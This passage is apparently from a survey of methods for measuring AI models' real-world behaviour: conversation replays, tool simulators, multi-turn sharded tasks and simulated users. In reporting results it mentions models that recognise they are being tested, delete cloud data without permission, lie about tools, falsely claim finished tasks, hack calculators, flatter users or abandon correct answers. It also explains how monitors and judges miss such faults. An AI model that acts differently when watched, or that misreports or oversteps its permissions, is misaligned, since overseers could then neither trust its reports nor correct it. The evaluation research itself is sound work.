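The traditional evaluations ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios meant to elicit scheming. The classifier identified nearly all of them as tests, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified as tests were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

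This is strong evidence that replays look much more like real use than ordinary tests do. It doesn't show that they are indistinguishable from real use, because a classifier can flag 5% of both groups for different reasons. The lower figures for replays in the other two columns may even mean that replays lack something present in real use. A commenter on the forum version of the announcement by Williams and colleagues suggested that tool errors make models suspect a test, and that real conversations contain more of these errors.

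The comparison also used the easiest case, in which the model itself had written the earlier replies in the prefix. In a replay before release, an older model wrote those replies, and the new model might detect that the style is not its own.

### Agents and their tools

An agent is much harder to replay, because its next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

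Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's own staff, with GPT-5.5 replaying sessions originally run by GPT-5.4. To make the tool results realistic, the simulator could read the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that date, look up past results of similar tool calls, and query network services without changing anything. A judge then saw the real and replayed endings and had to pick the real one. Its error rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5% when the simulator had all four aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

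The judge was also a language model, and the team had tuned the simulator against it, so a person or a newer model might still spot the difference. The original session is a less useful guide when the new model acts very differently from the original one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later use of the method, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

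That traffic came from several models, so the 0.76% isn't Astra's own rate in real use, and Astra may simply mention tests more often everywhere. OpenAI gives more weight to a head-to-head comparison, in which a judge mistook Astra's replay for the real session 42.6% of the time. It also found that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The close match for GPT-5.2 may still not hold for newer models.

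### Only one reply is new

The main limit of a replay for studying recurring patterns is that the conversation stops after one new reply. The user's messages are real, but the user wrote them to the old model. The user never sees the new model's reply, and the new model never has to continue from it.

An invented example shows what this can hide. Take an old model that never ends a reply with an offer to continue, and a new model that does so 5% of the time if its last reply had no offer and 60% of the time if it did. In the replay, no prefix contains an offer, so the measured rate is 5%. In real use, the model's own offers enter the history, and the rate in a long conversation settles higher:

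rate = 0.05 × (1 − rate) + 0.60 × rate, so rate = 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%

The forecast would be too low by a factor of about two, which is no worse than many forecasts in the real study. The error would be far larger for runs of offers. Someone who assumed that each reply had an independent 5% chance of containing an offer would expect eight in a row in about one of every 26 billion sets of eight replies, but they would occur in about one of every 320.

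Replay can also overstate how often the new model would make such offers. If the old model made them constantly, the new one might copy them from the prefix even though it would never have started making them on its own.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a single reply may miss how the user and the model adapt to each other, but report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. They give no figures for those experiments, but the claim is plausible when the goal is to estimate how often a behaviour occurs per reply across all traffic, as theirs was.

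Their breakdown of the errors also supports this. When GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own conversations, the history contained its earlier replies and users' reactions to them. Switching to GPT-5.2's prefixes removed both, and no category's rate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5. So the missing history seems to have limited influence on the average rate, unless other differences between the two sets of prefixes happened to cancel its effect.

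However, an average can hide a large change in long conversations. If 5% of replies come after turn 20, and the model's own history makes a behaviour ten times as common in those replies, the overall rate rises by only 45%. That increase would be easy to miss given errors of the size reported here, but a person who talks to the model for hours would see the behaviour ten times as often in the later replies.

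The preliminary result therefore leaves several patterns untested. A replay can't show whether a model grows more flattering as the user warms to it, how long it keeps repeating a move, or whether it helps a suspicion grow into a delusion over 50 messages. It also can't show whether users would have objected or left. The GPT-5.4 forecast may have missed the rise in emotional reliance because reliance builds up over many exchanges, but the environment could also have caused that error.

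For mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, OpenAI uses both replays and long conversations with simulated users, so that the exchange can develop in response to the model's replies.

A replay is still useful for some questions about long conversations. It shows how a model responds 40 turns into a real exchange, which few hand-written tests do. Researchers can also give two models the same prefixes, so a difference between the responses can't come from the models having attracted different users. They could sort the results by prefix length to see whether the gap between the models widens in longer conversations, although Williams and colleagues report only overall rates. Agents are a partial exception to the limit, because a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

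### How rare a fault can be and still appear

A replay that finds no cases of a behaviour does not show that the rate is zero. If the behaviour occurs in a share p of replies, the chance that n independent replies contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that an empty result still allows at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For 100,000 replies, the limit is 3 / 100,000, or 0.003%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same figure for a sample of this size. A service that sends 100 million replies a day could therefore produce 3,000 daily cases of a fault that never appeared in the replay.

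The formula assumes that the judge catches every case. If its recall is only 50%, the limit doubles to 0.006%.

Williams and colleagues also use a threshold of about 0.003% for their claim that GPT-5.4 brought no new kind of misalignment to ChatGPT, but they calculate it differently. They assumed that their audit would find any new fault that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A fault present in 0.00286% of conversations would appear about 20 times on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. If there were up to ten such faults, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

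The weak point is the assumption that the audit always catches a fault with ten cases. The ordering agent's quality checks caught roughly 18% of recurring problems, so an automated review can miss most of them. Calculator hacking is the only new fault this audit has been tested on, and it was much more common than a fault with ten cases.

OpenAI puts the lowest fault rate that replay can practically detect at about one case in 200,000 messages. By the formula, a researcher would need about 600,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at that rate. For rarer faults, Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and then correcting for the bias, but they say that red-teaming and other targeted tests remain necessary.

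### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Researchers without access to private conversations can take their prefixes from WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 WildChat conversations, then used the resulting rates to forecast those in real ChatGPT traffic. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations.

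That is surprisingly good for prefixes at least two years old, and it makes WildChat useful for telling common faults from rare ones. It is much less useful for comparing models. When the team used it to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The team also hid the models' reasoning from the judge, to match what outsiders can see. The average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 times to 3.1 times, but the difference was not statistically significant.

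Sheahan and Carroll ran a separate analysis on five models and 19 categories, so their figures are not comparable with the paper's. In their analysis, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat prefixes at a rate similar to the real one. However, Sheahan and Carroll generated the replies with OpenAI's full set of production safeguards. An outsider may not have those safeguards and would have no production data to check the result against.

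The forecasts were worst for six categories linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. This is unsurprising, because WildChat contains hardly any work with tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, but that the average error across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was 3.6 times. The two figures can't both come from the same kind of average, so a few extreme misses probably produced the 37.

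Most WildChat conversations are short, which also limits replays. A random sample of 100,000 would contain only about 3,700 with more than ten turns. If a replay of those 3,700 found no cases of some behaviour, that behaviour could still occur in the next reply in about one in 1,200 long conversations.

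## Controlled comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn behaviour

Logs and replays contain only what users happened to ask, so they can show that a model did badly at turn 20, but not whether it would have done better if the user had put everything into one message. To find out, a researcher has to give the model the same task twice, once in a single message and once spread over several turns.

Single-turn benchmarks make one half of that comparison easy to run and repeat, since every model gets the same prompts and gives one reply to each. Conversations are harder to control because two models that write different first replies will usually get different second messages, so their later replies can't be compared on the same input. A five-turn conversation also requires five replies from the model, plus the work of producing the user's messages.

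Anyone who uses a single-turn score to predict real use has to assume a model that does well on isolated prompts will do equally well over a conversation, inside a product with its own system prompt, memory and tools.

### An audit of alignment benchmarks

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the problem as a formula:

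behaviour = f(model, scaffolding, context)

Scaffolding is the rest of the deployed system, including its interface, and context is the users, their tasks and the oversight they work under. Suppose two clinics use the same model. One passes questions straight to it, and the other makes it ask about allergies and current medicines before it answers. The two systems will respond differently to a question about drug interactions, and testing the model without its scaffolding cannot reveal that difference.

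The paper therefore separates four levels of evidence:

| Level | What the evidence describes |
|---|---|
| Model | What training has built into the weights |
| Response | Single outputs to fixed prompts |
| Interaction | Conduct over several turns, such as clarifying a vague request |
| Deployment | The whole system at work, with its users, rules and oversight |

Two outside coders then scored 16 benchmarks from 0 to 2 on whether they explicitly measure each of eight properties of interaction. The coders agreed closely (kappa 0.87). No benchmark measures whether a model's answer helps the user check it. Only τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools under a company's policies, received even partial credit for measuring the user's control over how the model works. WildBench draws on real chat logs and includes five-turn histories, but it scores only a single reply.

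The 16 out of 16 result is less damning than it looks because Vishwarupe and colleagues chose the benchmarks themselves, and some, such as the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, were never meant to cover how people check answers. The more useful finding is that four benchmarks do test interaction, but each covers a different part of it, so a developer could do well on one and learn little about the parts the others cover.

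The team also ran its own small experiment, with 180 transcripts from three models under four sets of instructions, or 15 transcripts per combination. When the instructions told the model to help the user verify its answer, Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest under the plain chatbot instructions. A developer therefore can't assume that instructions that work for one model will work for another. However, the experiment varied only the instructions, so it doesn't show how much the number of turns by itself changes a model's behaviour.

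### The same task, whole or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of turns by cutting benchmark tasks into pieces called shards. One of their examples is a school maths problem that asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

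In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. Later messages add that he is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that some melt. A model that answers before the last message will say three hours. It then has to discard that answer, and can easily go wrong if it just adds time to it instead. For example, 24 snowballs melt in three hours, and replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, which gives 4.2 hours. This is still too low, because more snowballs melt during the extra time.

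A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It chose which piece to reveal next, at most one per turn, and reworded it to fit the conversation. Whenever the tested model attempted an answer, a program or a judge scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out, so the tested model could make several attempts in the sharded version but only one in the original.

Rewording the tasks could itself have lowered scores, so the researchers added a control that lists all the pieces as bullet points in one message. Scores on this control averaged 95.1% of those on the original wording. In the sharded conversations, which reveal the pieces over several turns, scores fell by 39% on average across 15 models and six kinds of task, from writing code to summarising documents.

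The 39% is a relative drop averaged over tasks, and the size of the drop varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.3% to 43.8% on database queries, but only from 90.2% to 64.3% on maths. Splitting the tasks into fewer parts hardly helped. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance became much less reliable as soon as the information was split over two turns.

Two further conditions tested whether reminders help. These are GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks:

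| What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with the earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message repeating all of them | 76.6 |

The last row is the most informative because its final message contains everything needed to answer, as in the second row, yet the score is 14 points lower. Something earlier in the conversation must be lowering the score, and the model's own premature answers are a likely cause.

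### Lower ability or less reliability

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model and condition, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. From the scores S₁ to S_N on one task they calculated three measures:

average = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well the model does in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. When the tasks arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points on a typical task. The researchers conclude that models mostly keep the ability to do the task but do it much less reliably.

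Part of this result comes from how aptitude and unreliability are defined. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, scored 100 or 0. If a model passes all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it passes only six, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. The whole drop in performance counts as unreliability, and aptitude starts to fall only when the model almost never passes. The small drop in aptitude therefore means that the models could still sometimes complete most tasks, which is a weaker claim than that they were nearly as capable as before.

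Randomness in word choice does not explain the unreliability in sharded conversations. Setting the temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on single messages from 17.8 to 2.8. Its unreliability in sharded conversations stayed at around 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Apparently, a small difference in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

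### Where newer models stand

All 15 models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, the drop was 33% instead of 39%. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on the same six kinds of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.137 lower when the task was given in pieces, Grok 4.5 scored 0.164 lower, and the much older GPT-4o 0.193 lower. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest drop. So the gap has narrowed, but much more slowly than single-turn scores have risen. Neither test includes the GPT-6 models, which may have narrowed it further.

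Results from other designs are less uniform. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. The drop may only reflect harder follow-up questions, a problem that sharding avoids. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of whether assistants use evidence from earlier in their history, GPT-5 stayed grounded in the right evidence in 76 of 100 cases across all three conversation states, while small open models did much worse.

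The software around the model can also lower performance in multi-turn conversations. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that search documents before answering. Splitting a question over several messages changed what the search found, even when the meaning stayed the same. A system's single-turn results did not predict how much its performance would drop.

### Editing the model's earlier replies

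To test whether a model's own replies cause the loss, Li and colleagues took finished sharded conversations and replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages, had the model write its final reply again, and scored the new reply.

Across 2,973 conversations, removing the models' earlier replies raised the average score only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that require calls to software tools but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, presumably because the earlier replies contained code worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its replies, while the other four models did better. On pass-or-fail tasks, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures.

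The edit also makes the history much shorter, and a shorter history might be easier for a model to handle regardless of its content. As a control, the team repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short version raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. The content of the replies therefore seems to matter more than their length, though the interval around the difference between the two gains extends almost 0.04 either way. The control also matched word counts rather than token counts, and one word repeated at length is unusual input for a model.

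The team then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than with the complete instruction. After each replacement, the model rewrote all its later replies to the same user messages. In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the final score. On average, about 32% of the replacements in a conversation helped, 58% changed nothing and 11% did harm. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference.

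The 63.7% and 0.027 figures measure different things. The 0.027 is an average over both successes and failures, while the 63.7% covers only selected failures, each of which had about six chances to improve. If rerunning a failed conversation unchanged fixed it 10% of the time, at least one of six independent reruns would succeed in 47% of conversations (1 − 0.9⁶), even if no edit helped.

The most important control is a rerun without an edit. Li and colleagues did this for 40 failed conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. Compared with these reruns, replacing a single reply raised scores by 0.085 on average. Of 219 replacements, 57 did better than the rerun, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference. Replacing all the replies in those conversations raised the score by 0.358. This is good evidence that a model's earlier replies can cause its later failures, but the control covers only one fairly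 small model and conversations that had already failed.

Even this evidence applies only to conversations in which the user's messages stay fixed. In the snowball problem, suppose the model had asked whether any snowballs melt, and the user answered that two melt every 15 minutes. If the model's question is replaced with "Acknowledged", the user seems to volunteer the fact. A real user who got such a bare reply might have complained, rephrased the question or left. The experiment therefore measures how the replies affect the model directly, but not how they affect it by changing what the user says next. This would be a serious omission in studying flattery or delusion, where the user's reaction is probably a large part of the process.

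*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) found a larger effect with a simpler version of the test, which ran 48 sharded maths problems with and without the model's earlier replies. Keeping the replies reduced GPT-4o-mini's final success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama 4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, which was not statistically significant. Mistral-7B often kept generating requests for more information after it had received everything needed to solve the problem.

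### The same question in real conversations

Messages in sharded tasks depend on each other more than messages in real chats do, because the model needs nearly every piece. Huang and colleagues instead used real chats from WildChat and ShareLM, another collection of donated conversations. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer users' later messages with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then judged each answer against the one written with the full history.

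Summarising each earlier reply in one sentence often produced better answers than keeping the full reply, partly because the models stopped repeating themselves. Keeping only the previous exchange was often enough. Removing all the model's replies reduced quality modestly, and removing the user's earlier messages as well reduced it greatly. In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the original chatbot rather than from the models being tested. When the earlier replies were each model's own, leaving them out often made little difference.

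A judge found errors carried over from earlier replies in 14.3% of the 729 GPT-5.2 replies the researchers searched. In one example from another part of the study, a user asked for code using one method of plotting data and later asked for a different method, but the model kept a setting that suited only the first. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 errors of the three main types disappeared.

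That result confirms where the errors came from, but not that the new answers were better. A model can't carry over a false claim about a novel if the claim is no longer in its history, so the error would disappear almost by definition. The researchers also did not report what happened when they reran the same replies with the history intact.

Real conversations thus support the finding that earlier replies can mislead a model, but suggest that the usual drop in performance is much smaller than 39%. Many real messages need little of the earlier conversation, and a person who notices a mistake can start again. The sharded results apply best to long tasks in which every detail matters.

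### What a second reply reveals

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested how five models react when a user questions an answer. Linguists use the word "repair" for the ways people fix misunderstandings in conversation. They gave the models 2,511 maths problems that had an answer and 2,600 that had none. They then asked "Are you sure?", asked the same about the specific answer, or suggested the answer 36, which was never correct.

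Four of the models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, got between 95% and 98% of the answerable problems right on the first reply, but they responded differently to the follow-up. Claude kept about 98% of its correct answers, while DeepSeek abandoned between 31% and 43%, depending on the wording. GPT-4o also tended to keep its answers, and repeated over 70% of its wrong ones. Claude was much easier to sway when a problem had no answer, and gave the suggested answer of 36 a total of 1,127 times.

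(The paper also has a table that puts DeepSeek's accuracy on answerable problems after the follow-up at 37%. This does not fit the other figures, which imply about 62%, so the rates at which models kept their answers seem the safer guide.)

The team then trained a simple classifier to identify the model from the words in its reply. It was right for 59% of first replies and 85% of second replies, compared with 20% for guessing. Lachenmaier and colleagues call these replies the second and fourth turns because they count each message as a turn. Most of the gain came from models that had been hard to tell apart. GPT-4o and Phi-4 each roughly doubled their F1 score, while Claude was already easy to recognise from its first reply.

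So a second reply can contain information about a model that is missing from the first, though it's less clear that the extra turn is the reason. The first replies are all worked solutions to maths problems, which leave little room for style, while "Are you sure?" invites an apology, a defence or a fresh attempt. A more open question might have separated the models in a single turn. There were also three times as many second replies, which may have given the classifier more to learn from. The change in behaviour is stronger evidence for the value of a second turn than the classifier's results are, because a developer could not have learned from scores on the original problems that one of four similar models gives up a third of its correct answers when a user doubts them.

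### Training that narrows the gap

A model that can solve a problem given in one message already has the ability it needs, and training might teach it to use that ability in a conversation. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) took this approach in two stages. The first stage trained models on example conversations to wait or ask for missing information until they had enough. In the second stage, two copies of the same model worked on the same problem. One copy received all the information in a single message, and the other received it over a conversation that included its own replies. Training pushed the second copy's word probabilities for the final answer towards the first copy's.

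They measured success by the share of the gap that training closed:

recovery = (score in pieces after training − score in pieces before) / (score in one message before − score in pieces before)

For Llama 3.1 8B on maths, the figure is (71.7 − 44.7) / (71.5 − 44.7), or about 100%. For Phi-4 it is (82.4 − 61.2) / (89.4 − 61.2), or 75%. The figures for the other three models were between these two or matched the higher one. Single-turn scores changed little, except in the smallest model, which lost 7.6 points when all the pieces came in one message. Four methods without training, such as telling the model to wait, helped only slightly or made results worse.

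The experiment also provides some evidence about the cause. Llama 3.1 8B reached 55.6% with only the first stage, 60.0% when the second stage was added with prewritten replies in the history, and 71.7% when the second stage used the model's own replies instead. Much of the improvement therefore came from the model learning to handle its own earlier replies.

These models are small (3 to 14 billion parameters), and the test had only about 100 maths problems. The training conversations also had the same structure as the test, with a cooperative user who eventually supplies every fact. In an early check, the Llama model did about as well when the user gave false numbers and later corrected them. But real users may also change their goal or never mention the missing detail, and a model that has learned to wait could then annoy them.

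Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained two small Qwen models to keep a note of at most 256 tokens, which the model rewrites after each message and uses in place of the conversation. With this method, the smaller model's accuracy on sharded maths problems rose from 20% to 80%. Part of that gain must come from learning to write useful notes, which the untrained model had never practised. The model also saw the full question again at every turn, which makes the task easier than the original. More surprisingly, models trained this way also beat models trained on full histories when both received the full history.

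Both results suggest that the gap can be changed by training and is not a fixed limit of language models. Measurements of multi-turn behaviour may therefore become outdated quickly, because the next version of a model could have had such training.

### Accuracy that falls without warning

Şenol's second experiment suggests that a model that is losing track may not show the confusion or self-contradiction a user might expect. The experiment used 100-turn conversations in which each message updated something like a budget or a warehouse inventory and then asked a question about it. A program calculated the right answer at every turn.

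When three models received the full conversation history, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. This happened even when the questions stayed easy throughout. In those conversations, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 10% and 14% with the full history, and between 82% and 86% when the model instead received a correct summary of the current state and the new message.

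Şenol also tracked signs that a monitor could use without knowing the right answer. The figures for GPT-4o-mini with the full history were:

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency: repeated attempts give the same answer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence: steps of the reasoning do not contradict each other | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability: repeated attempts have similar wording | 0.94 | 0.98 |

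Accuracy fell almost to zero, while coherence barely changed and stability rose. Consistency also fell, but only long after most of the accuracy was lost. A model that has recorded the wrong number of crates can reason correctly from that number and reach the same wrong total every time. A judge that checks such a transcript for fluency or contradictions would probably pass it, and only someone who recalculated the inventory would notice the error.

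A monitor that did know whether each answer was right would still struggle with a single conversation, because it has so few answers to work with. Suppose it averages the last W answers from each of m conversations and raises an alarm when the average is too low. The smallest drop it can reliably detect is roughly:

drop = (1.645 × σ₀ + 0.842 × σ₁) / √(m × W)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. The constants are set for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. If accuracy starts at 80% and W is 20, the smallest drop the monitor can reliably detect is about 24 percentage points in one conversation, or about 5 points if it pools 18 conversations. Checking repeatedly makes the smallest detectable drop larger. The collapse in the experiment was much larger than 24 points, but it began at the first turn, before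 a monitor could measure a baseline.

The models were fairly old and weak, partly because the questions were too easy to test a stronger one, so the result gives no reason to expect current models to fail by turn 20. The experiment also doesn't show what caused the collapse, because the correct summary removed the model's earlier replies, shortened the text and combined the updates all at once. Şenol did not run the long conversations with only the user's messages, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the model's own mistakes and how much from having to add up a hundred updates.

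## Simulated users and models talking to each other

In Laban and colleagues' sharded tasks, the simulated user only had to reveal one piece of the task at a time. Other researchers give a model a goal and a personality and have it write the user's side of the whole conversation.

Unlike a replay, a conversation with a simulated user continues after the tested model's first new reply. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations and change one factor at a time, such as the system prompt. They can also test situations that would put a real person at risk, such as a chat with someone who is becoming delusional. The method is also cheap. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), each simulated maths tutoring conversation cost $0.09 in the best set-up, compared with $5.33 for one with a paid participant. The value of the results depends on how closely the simulated user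 resembles a person.

### How a simulated user works

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a real conversation and summarises the user's goal, such as creating a CV for an accounts job, in under 20 words. The simulator receives this goal and a persona, which is either "a human user" or a character who fits the goal, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. Its prompt says that people make typos, spread information over several messages and "tend to be lazy because typing requires effort", but also tells it not to overdo this.

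Chat models have learned to write the assistant's side of a conversation and can revert to it when simulating a user. With GPT models, the researchers therefore swapped the labels in the conversation history, marking the simulator's messages as the assistant's and the chatbot's replies as the user's.

The simulator had to continue until turn 4. After that it could end the conversation by writing a special marker, and the program stopped every conversation after turn 10. These limits are reasonable for short tasks, but they mean the simulator can't stop at turn 2 or still be talking at turn 500, as some people in Moore and colleagues' logs were.

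### Comparisons with real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 paid participants and 31 language models, acting as user simulators, play the same customers in 165 τ-bench tasks involving flight bookings or shop orders. The agent was always GPT-5.2 in the main comparison.

For each habit, they compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

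similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gave a similarity score of about 48. Only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gave a score of about 7. An overall index combined such scores with how closely the agent's success rate and the customers' ratings matched between simulated and human customers. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

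Simulators tended to volunteer more details at the start than human customers did, and made fewer accusations when things went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. A company that relied on the most lenient simulator would expect a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, an underestimate of almost 40%.

The participants were acting too, and someone returning an imaginary parcel may be less careful about details than someone who wants a refund. τ-bench also counts a task as complete only if the database ends in exactly the expected state, and participants considered 70.6% of the "failed" conversations successful. The study is therefore good evidence that simulators change the measured success rate, but the size of the gap might differ with real customers.

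Liu and colleagues avoided the acting problem by using 1,000 existing dialogues from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with at least four user turns on a single task. They compared these with the conversations of seven simulators on eight dimensions: length, language, errors, intent, feedback, emotion, knowledge and personal details. Some of the results were:

| User | Words per conversation | Distance from real feedback | Distance from real personal details |
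|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM, trained on real user messages | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic persona | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, tailored persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The distances compare how often each kind of feedback or personal detail appeared with simulated and real users, and zero would be a perfect match. Simulated users generally gave more praise and revealed more about themselves than real users did, so the chatbot rarely received vague requests or complaints from unhappy users. Tailoring the persona to the task increased the oversharing. UserLM came closest to real users on most of these measures, but it had been trained on WildChat, which also supplied some of the test dialogues.

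Some of the extra praise may have been deserved, because the real people were mostly talking to older chatbots, while every simulator talked to GPT-4o mini. A fairer comparison would have had people use GPT-4o mini too.

More capable models aren't reliably better at simulating users. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5 was not much better at imitating a particular user than an 8-billion-parameter model that hadn't been trained for the task. Training the small model to pass as the real user helped more. Instructions meant to make a model more realistic can also lower its overall score. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on their own findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks.

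### Pushback and other hard cases

A simulated user in a study of flattery has to object when a real user would. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared users' real next messages with simulated ones in WildChat conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

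That simulator responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. After an endorsement, it disputed 16% of the positions judged correct and 58% of the others, while real users disputed 7% and 12%. A sycophancy test with this simulator would be misleading, because the simulated user would often correct flattery that a real user would accept. But another GPT-based simulator and two Claude simulators were close to real users, so researchers need to check the simulator they use.

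A general rating of realism is a poor substitute for such checks. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, a judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and the reference dialogues 0.772. The judge's instructions rewarded sustained follow-up, which favoured the longer simulated conversations. The scores were nearly equal on contextual awareness and clarity, which depend less on length.

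### Whether simulated ratings match real ones

Even if a simulator doesn't write like a person, it could still show which assistant people prefer. Dou and colleagues tested this with 909 conversations in which 107 paid participants used nine assistants for maths tutoring and document writing. Participants chose a problem or topic from a list, or supplied their own topic, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users and, with a separate prompt, rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

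The simulator did best when given a profile of the real person's habits, such as message length and how they asked for clarification, drawn from that person's conversation. The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of an assistant and a difficulty level or document type, and calculated the rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

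We can infer little about individual conversations from these correlations. When two people used the same assistant on the same maths problem, their ratings differed 85% of the time. If people and the rater both gave lower scores on harder problems, whichever assistant was involved, that could also explain some of the agreement in tutoring.

The profiles could also inflate the correlation. If an assistant did badly, the person may have become curt and critical, and the profile would carry that attitude into the simulation. The simulated conversation might then receive a low rating because of the profile rather than the assistant.

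Small differences between assistants remain hard to measure. When the team used its best simulators to test 18 assistants, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction quality in document writing, and the other, Phi-3 Medium, scored 5.57. Such a test can identify a very weak assistant, but ranking the other 17 reliably would take a much larger sample.

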